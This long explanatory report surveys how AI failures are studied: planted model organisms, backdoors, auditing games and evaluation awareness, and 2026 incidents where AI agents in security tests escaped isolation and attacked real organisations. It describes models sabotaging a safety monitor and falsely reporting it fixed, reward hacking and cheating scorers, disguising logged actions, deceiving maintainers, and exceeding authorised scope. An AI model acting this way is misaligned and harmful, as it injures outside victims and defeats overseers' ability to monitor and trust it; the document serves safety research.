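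The closest these tests come is hiding an instruction in a tool's reply, such as an order to send the user's data to a stranger. The agents Mazumder and Lia tested resisted most of these instructions. But the harmful aim in these cases is an attacker's, and an agent can avoid serving it by ignoring the instruction.

A tester could also replace the model's reply with a harmful command, using the same kind of tool that now cuts replies short. This would test whether the surrounding software blocks the command. Because the tester wrote the command, the test would not show how often the model would produce one itself, or what it would do next if the software blocked it. Studying those questions requires a model that misbehaves without a script, which is why some researchers deliberately train models to misbehave.

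The measure of success would also have to change. Netflix can monitor how many videos users start because a broken service usually lowers that number, but an agent with a harmful aim may keep completing its tasks. For example, a purchasing agent that had learned to favour one supplier could recover from every timeout, pay every invoice exactly once and get a perfect score on a test like Li's.

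## AI models trained to misbehave for testing

To study a fault in a language model, researchers can train an ordinary model further until it shows a chosen harmful trait, then test whether auditors can detect the trait and whether more training removes it. They call the trained model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Because they know which trait they planted, they can tell when a method has missed it. When misbehaviour arises naturally, researchers often don't know what a method should have found, so the experiments in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) use planted traits.

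Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued for this approach in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* in August 2023. A model is misaligned when its aims differ from those its developers intended. They worried, for example, that a model might perform well in training so that its developers would release it, and then pursue a different goal. They wrote that there was hardly any strong evidence about such failures, and proposed to get some by producing the failures in the laboratory.

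The best-known early result is "Sleeper Agents", from 2024. Hubinger and colleagues gave models backdoors, harmful behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, and found that these behaviours survived safety training. A developer whose model had picked up such a behaviour by accident could therefore complete the same training and wrongly believe the model was safe. The experiment could not show how likely such an accident is, since the researchers planted the behaviour themselves.

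### Finding a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a particular problem, and other people try to find the problem without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how developers score a model's answers instead of doing what users want. They instilled this objective by training the model on documents describing the behaviour, then trained it to conceal the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

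Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 20% to 99%. More rounds with the same people would not help, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic got round this in July 2025 by replacing the human teams with AI agents. An agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine the activity inside a model. Working alone, an agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and it often failed because it had settled on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

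Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were key to winning, and an outside auditor who can only talk to a model can do neither. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game in which this kind of access was not enough to identify models trained to deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities.

### Estimating what testers missed

The software engineer Harlan Mills used planted faults to estimate how many natural ones remain in a program. In fault seeding, as Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, describes it, engineers add S faults without telling the testers, who then find s of them. If natural faults are equally easy to find and the testers have found n of those, the estimated natural total is

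N = n × S/s

Suppose the testers find 15 of 20 planted faults and 6 natural ones. The estimated total of natural faults is 6 × 20/15 = 8, so two probably remain. This estimate is rough even if natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Finding 15 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate between about 51% and 91%, which puts the natural total anywhere from 7 to 12. The range would be wider if it also accounted for chance in how many natural faults the testers found.

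The estimate can be much further off if the natural faults are harder to find than the planted ones. Suppose the program has 20 natural faults and the testers find only 30% of them. They still find 6 and still estimate 8, but 14 remain instead of 2. They couldn't detect this error from their counts. If testers find a share p of the planted faults and q of the natural ones, the estimate is on average about q/p of the true number. In this example, q/p is 0.3/0.75, or 40%.

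The formula needs a change before it suits AI models, because an auditor is often looking for a single serious trait and hopes not to find it. When n is zero, the estimate is zero however bad the audit was. It is more useful to ask how far a clean audit should reassure anyone. Let h be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a hidden trait, and p the chance that the audit would find it. If the audit raises no false alarms, the chance that the trait is still there after a clean result is

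h(1 − p) / (1 − hp)

If h is 10% and p is 75%, a clean audit lowers the chance to 2.7%. But if auditors measured that 75% on planted traits and would find only 30% of natural ones, a clean audit actually lowers the chance only to 7.2%.

### Fifty-six altered models

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to measure detection rates on a larger scale. They started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave each copy one of 14 traits. One copy subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. Another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and a third fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that pass the tests.

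The researchers planted each trait in two ways. They trained some copies of the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which displayed the trait, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown it. At first the copies often confessed when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. One taught them evasive answers, and the other also penalised confessions. Applying all four combinations of training to each of 14 traits produced 56 models.

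The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model and then listed ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of the ten was right. They repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
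| Chat, and answers whose opening words the auditor had supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, and messages the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, and the model's continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

For the last three, a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts, without which the same techniques did no better than chat. Having the tested model write the user's part works because its training against confessions covered only its own answers. For example, the model that praised Anthropic researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the agent what to test. The honesty tool did harm because it made models admit to misbehaviour they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

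The way a model was trained affected the agent's success at least as much as the tools did. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessions, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. In the calculation above, a clean audit with a 22.2% success rate would lower a 10% chance of a hidden trait only to 8%. With the best tool on the easiest models, where the agent succeeded 86.6% of the time, the chance would fall to 1.5%.

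Even those figures overstate how well the agent does, because it has to make ten guesses about every model, including one that wasn't trained to misbehave. Somebody would have to check all ten and reject the wrong ones before calling an audit clean.

The planted traits are not always reliable. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions built on a smaller model, Qwen3 14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on 13 of them. To pass, a model had to show its trait on more than half of the prompts meant to set it off, and clearly more often than an unaltered Qwen3 14B. Only seven passed. The paper's new detection method worked on all seven. But an auditor who examined all 13 models and found seven traits could have a success rate (s/S in fault seeding) of 54% or 100%, depending on whether S, the number of seeded faults,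 includes the other six.

### Five Claude models, three of them saboteurs

Anthropic uses its existing Claude models to help develop new ones, so a malicious model would have plenty of opportunities to sabotage the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company's usual pre-release checks would catch such a model. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of Anthropic's internal code, and trained three copies on examples of sabotage in real company work. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one copy made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the monitor was fixed.

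Two other models, without the sabotage training, served as controls. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with the five models. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results without knowing which model was which. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each control.

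The automated agent's scores and overall report exposed only the most blatant saboteur. Its notes on single conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but the averages hid this evidence because all five models, including the controls, misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. Treutlein and colleagues say that the scores alone would have been enough if the controls had behaved as well as the released model.

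This is good evidence that the checks can catch a model that makes no effort to hide. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything from auditors, and the sabotage spread to programming tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Bowman more to find. AuditBench suggests that the success rate would be much lower against models trained to conceal their behavior.

### Removing the fault

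Auditors who find a trait still need a way to remove it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for remedies for ten failures. The researchers did not plant these failures, which were already present in small open models and included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), revealing private information and obeying instructions hidden in data.

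For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, which the other agents could also see. The score used the share of the possible improvement that a method had achieved on each of three to five tests:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

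A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the shares closed on each test with a geometric mean, which is zero if even one test shows no improvement. They disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and used another test, which the agents never saw, to check whether the improvement was real.

The top method reduced the failure on the unseen test in all ten cases. Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed remedies for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were lucky. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison.

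In another test, closer to how a company might use the method, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's alignment training. About 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 chose data to raise the model's score on that kind of audit, so the result may overstate how much the model improved in other situations.

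A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. Most often, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Planting known cheats, a technique called fault seeding, could help estimate how many real ones the monitor missed. If the monitor caught 80% of the planted cheats, the estimated total would rise from 39 to about 49, assuming the real cheats were no harder to spot.

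Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive long further training, so their work does not overturn "Sleeper Agents". The agents also worked only on failures they could measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many alignment research tasks are hard to judge, and that automated work on them could contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A high score would then make people more confident in a model that was still unsafe.

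A hidden trait is harder to remove. If developers know the trigger for a backdoor, they can train the model on prompts that contain it. When bad behaviour has no identifiable trigger, they have to use general safety examples, according to *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026). Some training can also strengthen a bad tendency the model already has. This can happen with consistency training, a proposed cure for sycophancy that teaches a model to give the same answer when irrelevant details of a prompt change.

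### Do planted traits resemble natural ones?

All of these detection rates apply to natural traits only if planted traits are about as hard to find. The same problem arises with faults planted in ordinary software. Planting can make a trait easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal activity, whereas a trait that developed gradually might be spread more widely.

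Planting a trait in a model can also hide the trait by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule, such as one for when to recommend buying a car. These models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so when an auditor asked one to explain its decision, it gave no reasons. An undamaged model might have revealed the rule. On a standard test of conversation, the 80 models scored 86% as high as the original model.

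Wang and colleagues then retrained the models with a gentler method that compares good and bad answers. They also tested the logit lens, an interpretability tool that shows which words rank highest partway through a model's calculation. Where retraining restored more of a model's general ability, the logit lens also tended to become better at revealing the rule. They found a similar pattern in the 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which had harmless quirks planted by up to seven recipes. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A researcher who tested it on only one recipe could easily have concluded that it was excellent or useless, depending on the recipe.

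Their remedy is to blend the trained model with the original:

W = (1 − q) × W₀ + q × W₁

Here W₀ is the original model's internal numbers, W₁ is the trained model's, and q is a number between 0 and 1. Lowering q makes the model more natural but weakens the planted trait, so researchers can look for a value that keeps the trait while damaging the model as little as possible.

A model may also show the planted behaviour without having anything like the motive behind it. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveys seven families of open model organisms and finds limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs their behaviour suggests. A model that has only learned to give a false answer may not be lying in any useful sense, so a lie detector that doesn't flag it may still be working correctly.

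Emergent misalignment falls between harmful traits that researchers plant in a model and those that nobody planted. Researchers deliberately train a model on something narrow, such as insecure computer code, and as a result it starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports results for three models trained on medical, financial or sports material. On 168 prompts from outside those subjects, the models gave misaligned answers between 27% and 35% of the time.

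Other models misbehaved without a planted cause. One of the controls in Anthropic's audit gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Nobody had trained Chen and colleagues' agents to cheat either, yet in eight of the 39 cases they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. One agent kept resubmitting the same model and called doing so "the rational move".

These cases show that models can develop dishonest behaviour on their own, which makes the planted versions less far-fetched than they were in 2023. But the planted saboteurs had learned to damage a particular company and sometimes wrote that this was their goal, while the agents that cheated on their own were trying to get a better score on their task and had an excuse ready. An auditor who had practised only on saboteurs might look for a hostile goal and overlook an agent that had none.

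A reader commenting on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* doubted that early model organisms were strong evidence about what happens outside experiments, but expected more from later ones. For now, a method that fails on many kinds of planted trait probably deserves little trust. If it succeeds, it should still be tested on misbehaviour that arose by accident.

### Small models and large ones

Most of these experiments use models much smaller than the leading ones, because small models are cheaper to train and researchers can examine their insides. But results from small models can be misleading. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, training on insecure code had only a weak effect on a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), so the researchers did their main experiments on one with 20 billion. They might have concluded that the problem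 was minor if they had tested only the smaller model.

The number of parameters is not a reliable measure of a model's ability. The Llama model used in AuditBench has 70 billion, but *Did you lie?* cites a ranking that places it below a newer model with 2 billion. The Llama model also has a limited ability to report on its own state, which could make it a poor subject for tests that ask a model about itself.

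Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that remedies found on small models can work on larger ones. Remedies that their agents found on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In separate runs, agents reduced all ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. However, these failures, such as sycophancy, had obvious symptoms. A larger model might be better at hiding a trait, and these results don't test that.

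### When a model recognises the test

A language model may notice that it is in a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Chaos engineers don't have this problem with servers, because a server that loses its connection behaves the same way whether an engineer or a digger cut the cable. In one test, a supposed manager pressed a model that Anthropic had trained to sabotage to release another model without permission. The saboteur reasoned that if this was a test, refusing would build trust and give it more freedom to do damage later. It refused, and the auditor could see the motive only because the model had written it down.

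*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and programming sessions, and answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether it came from an evaluation. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because a question that works well on one can be almost useless on another.

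Their measure, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The newest model from each of the three large developers scored highest among that developer's models:

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
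| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 (GPT-5.4) |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |

Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Some of Anthropic's increase may reflect model size, because its oldest entry, Claude Haiku 4.5, is one of the company's smaller models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since released stronger models, which will detect tests more often if the trend has continued.

The scores also depend on which records the researchers choose. In one comparison, every model judged sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, whatever the task. The identity of the model that produced a record explained about 11% of the variation in the answers, so a test set with the wrong mix of source models could change the ranking of the models being tested.

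Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested. They treat the result as an upper limit on how often a model would notice a test unprompted, assuming that it answers honestly. How often models mention being tested in their written reasoning gives a lower limit. In earlier work that Li and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs designed to provoke scheming, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training. Other researchers have altered the internal activity associated with recognising tests and found that models' behaviour on safety tests changed too, so recognition affects at least some results.

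A model can make a harmful trait harder for auditors to find even if it recognises only some of their tests. Suppose the trait appears in 1% of situations the model thinks are real. If the model mistakes every test for real use, auditors need about 300 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the trait at least once. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, they need about 3,000. An automated auditor might be able to run that many, but the calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test. The standard scenarios in Petri, the automated auditing program that Anthropic uses, mostly offer dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and those are probably among the easiest to recognise.

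## AI security tests that reached real systems in 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several real organisations while developers were testing how well the agents could hack. Developers run these tests before release to find out which safeguards a model will need. They switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because these would hide what the model can do.

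These tests measured capability. They were not fault injection, because nobody had planted a harmful trait in the models or wanted them to attack outsiders. But researchers trying to provoke dangerous behaviour in a capable model would need much the same setup, with few safeguards on the model and a closed environment around it. The 2026 tests show how such an environment can fail.

### How OpenAI's agents got out

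The most serious incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. In July 2026 OpenAI gave the tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol and to an internal research model, which it had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release.

According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet connection. The agents had to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared internal service that supplied it. A flaw in that service could defeat the isolation of every agent at once, much as losing all its caches defeated Amazon's redundancy. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the service.

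The agents also used the service to find one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what they did. Two investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked on it with a third from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

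Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They took passwords and keys, some private data and four private code repositories. They got from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also misused a customer's account at one outside company and a customer's program at another.

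Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents therefore looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI says they were searching for the solutions online, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's account is more specific and draws on about 1,300 transcripts, but the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

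### Eleven days to a useful alarm

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet during training. Around the same time, an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload the software service. Staff discover that agents had taken control of it, and they rebuild it |
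| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It announced that it had caught an autonomous AI agent and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

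The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI and took full control of one of its servers. Waiting for people to investigate before stopping a test is too slow when agents work this fast.

On 27 June, though, people were watching and correctly identified the source but let the test continue, so speed was not the problem. OpenAI has since required its staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

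OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. I give that claim limited weight, because the company revised its monitoring after studying this incident. A fairer test would use misbehaviour that the monitor's developers had not seen.

A monitor also needs records that the agents cannot alter. METR found that agents successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two findings may concern different records. In either case, a monitor should be independent of the agents, just as EBR-II's emergency shutdown was independent of the effect under test.

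### An open connection that nobody noticed

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the first in April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that supplies and helps run such tests. The models therefore did not need to escape the test environment.

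In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it about an hour later. An internal test model broke into a third organisation's application. None of the victims Anthropic could reach had noticed.

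If Anthropic had first tried a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, the chance of including any of the six would have been about 4%. Starting small protected EBR-II, but it would probably have revealed nothing here. The danger was concentrated in environments with an open connection. An engineer could have checked for one before the test by trying to reach an outside website. Anthropic agrees that careful checks of this kind could have helped.

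The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that its action would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic finds this pattern hopeful but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. Even the newest model stopped only after it had broken in, so a tester could not have relied on its judgement to contain the test.

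Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in a similar accident at Irregular, OpenAI's models received internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the test.

### The British institute's open internet

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to break into a simulated network. In ten of these runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

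In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided, because somebody was careful.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, beginning four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. AISI's general security monitoring then detected unusual traffic, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. Nobody had been watching the tests as they ran. AISI admits that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

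Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or about 21% of the 43 it attempted. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, out of 35 attempts. These are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave, because one agent left instructions online that later agents found and used. Some prompts also wrongly led agents to believe that they could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. OpenAI notes in its account of the same tests that the agents had no explicit instructions about how they could use the open internet.

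### Four safeguards compared

ChAP, Netflix's tool for automated failure experiments, caps the share of traffic at risk and stops an experiment when too many viewers can't watch. The AI tests had much weaker protection:

| | Was exposure capped? | Was there an automatic stop? | Was someone watching? | Could the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only by isolation, which failed | No | Yes, but staff let an earlier run continue | Partly: companies can replace keys, but not recall copied code and data |
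| Anthropic | Only by isolation, which was missing | No | No, a later review found the incidents | Partly: the malicious software was online for an hour and had already run |
| AISI | No, internet access was deliberate | No | Only through general monitoring | Mostly: the main attack failed, and AISI helped remove what the agents had left |

OpenAI and Anthropic intended their tests to reach no real systems and had nothing in place to limit the damage if they did. An agent with an internet connection can reach almost anyone, so running fewer agents would not have capped the harm to any one victim. Limiting which outside systems the agents could contact would have done more to reduce the harm, and AISI is now building such controls into its simulated networks.

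### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the internal research model and models derived from it on 25 July. A developer can rely on switching off a dangerous model only if it knows where the model is running, and OpenAI had trouble finding every copy. Staff had reported everything in that family of models shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July the company found another version and shut that down too.

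Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began. According to *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically written entry in the OECD's incident database, the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

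Some of OpenAI's changes resemble chaos engineering. It is adding automated probes that regularly test its security controls, and it plans to have its own models look for ways through them. The hypothesis in such an experiment is that the barriers will hold, and the deliberate failure is a harmless escape attempt instead of a server shutdown. This would test the containment before anyone puts a dangerous agent inside it.

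Development of more capable models continued after the incidents. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concern that safeguards might not be enough. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, with what the company describes as stricter protection against misuse. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and The Decoder says these investigations could take weeks or months. METR itself spent six days on site at OpenAI, and its work there did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the company's planned remedies.

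### The same behaviour in a simulation

AISI later tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in an entirely simulated world, again with the model's cybersecurity filters off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of the model's runs ended in a completed supply-chain attack that nobody had sanctioned. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts software that other people will install. Astra deceived simulated developers and delivered malicious code, as Mythos 5 had tried to do with real developers in July.

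Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. AISI could not have let these attacks finish on the live internet to see how a change of wording affected them.

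OpenAI nevertheless describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results could be right, because a model may behave better in everyday work but worse when a difficult hacking task gives it a reason to exceed its scope. A safety test that used only everyday work could miss the worse behaviour.

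The main weakness of AISI's result is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation (evaluation awareness). This could have lowered the measured rate if Astra behaved better because it was being tested, but it might also have raised the rate if Astra attacked more freely because it thought nobody could get hurt. An inflated rate would be less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation and did real damage.

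The 29.2% also depends partly on how easily the simulated reviewers could be fooled. Punto Informatico describes one who fell for the deception and approved the malicious code, whereas the real maintainer in July refused. How often the model tried to attack would be a better measure of its willingness to do so.

### The price of a realistic imitation

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its most protected part in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had turned off internet access. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup mistake again gave the models more access than intended, this time to internal parts of the simulated network. The mistake made the test easier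 but did not expose any outsider to an attack.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the simulated network had no security staff responding to the intrusion, no real users, no cloud login services and none of the old equipment most companies have accumulated. AISI also had to switch off one Windows protection because it did not work well inside the simulation. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The simulation could therefore make an attack look either easier or harder than it would be at a particular company.

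Realistic tests also take a long time to build, and they can quickly become too easy. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. The two newest models now differ on this network only in speed and cost, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra against 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor.

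## Can dangerous AI failures be rehearsed safely?

Whether engineers can safely cause a failure depends mainly on five conditions. They need to limit the harm, be able to undo it, know which faults matter, and know what normal operation looks like. The system also has to behave the same way in the test as it would outside it.

| Case | Limit on the harm | Way to undo it | Known list of faults | Measure of normal operation | Same behaviour in a test |
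|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix's automated experiments | Yes, at most 5% of a region's traffic | Yes, viewers lose a few minutes | Mostly | Yes, video starts | Yes |
| Disaster drills at Google and Meta | Usually, with some accidents | Mostly | No, Facebook had never drilled the loss of its backbone | Yes | Machines yes, but staff may prepare |
| EBR-II reactor | Yes, by calculation | No, if the core had melted | Yes, as far as anyone knew | Yes, power and temperature | Yes |
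| Models trained to misbehave | Yes, while the model stays confined | Yes, researchers can delete it | Only the planted traits | Partly, a harmful model can still do its tasks well | Not always |
| AI security tests of 2026 | Not once agents reached the internet | Partly | No | Poorly, since the task was to break in | Not always |
| A misaligned AI able to take over | No | No, if it succeeds | No | Unclear, it might work well until it acted | Unlikely |

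Engineers can often manage without one of these conditions. Facebook's list of faults was incomplete, but the company survived and could add the missing one. A limit on the harm is probably the most valuable of the five, because people who survive a bad experiment can correct their other mistakes. Without that limit, they have to predict correctly before the experiment starts.

### The argument that the method fails

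Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case against relying on trial and error in 2022. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is his list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Applied to deliberate failure, it has three premises:

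1. People learn from a failure only if some of them survive it.
2. A sufficiently capable AI with the wrong aims might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.
3. Failures that researchers cause in weaker or confined AIs differ from that one in ways that matter.

If all three hold, people must make such an AI safe without ever having tested it in the conditions that matter. Yudkowsky calls this getting it right on the "first critical try". He doesn't claim the problem is impossible, and he thinks that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed, as they usually do in science.

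### How much people can learn beforehand

Hardly anyone disputes that people can't learn from a failure that kills them, so the objections concern what they can learn beforehand. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano accepts the first, that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejects the second, that experiments and failures before then can teach nothing about alignment.

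Yudkowsky does say in his list that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, so the two men's stated views are closer than this suggests. Max Harms, who defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, describes the disagreement more usefully. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Harms as saying that people will learn a lot from present AI, but not nearly enough.

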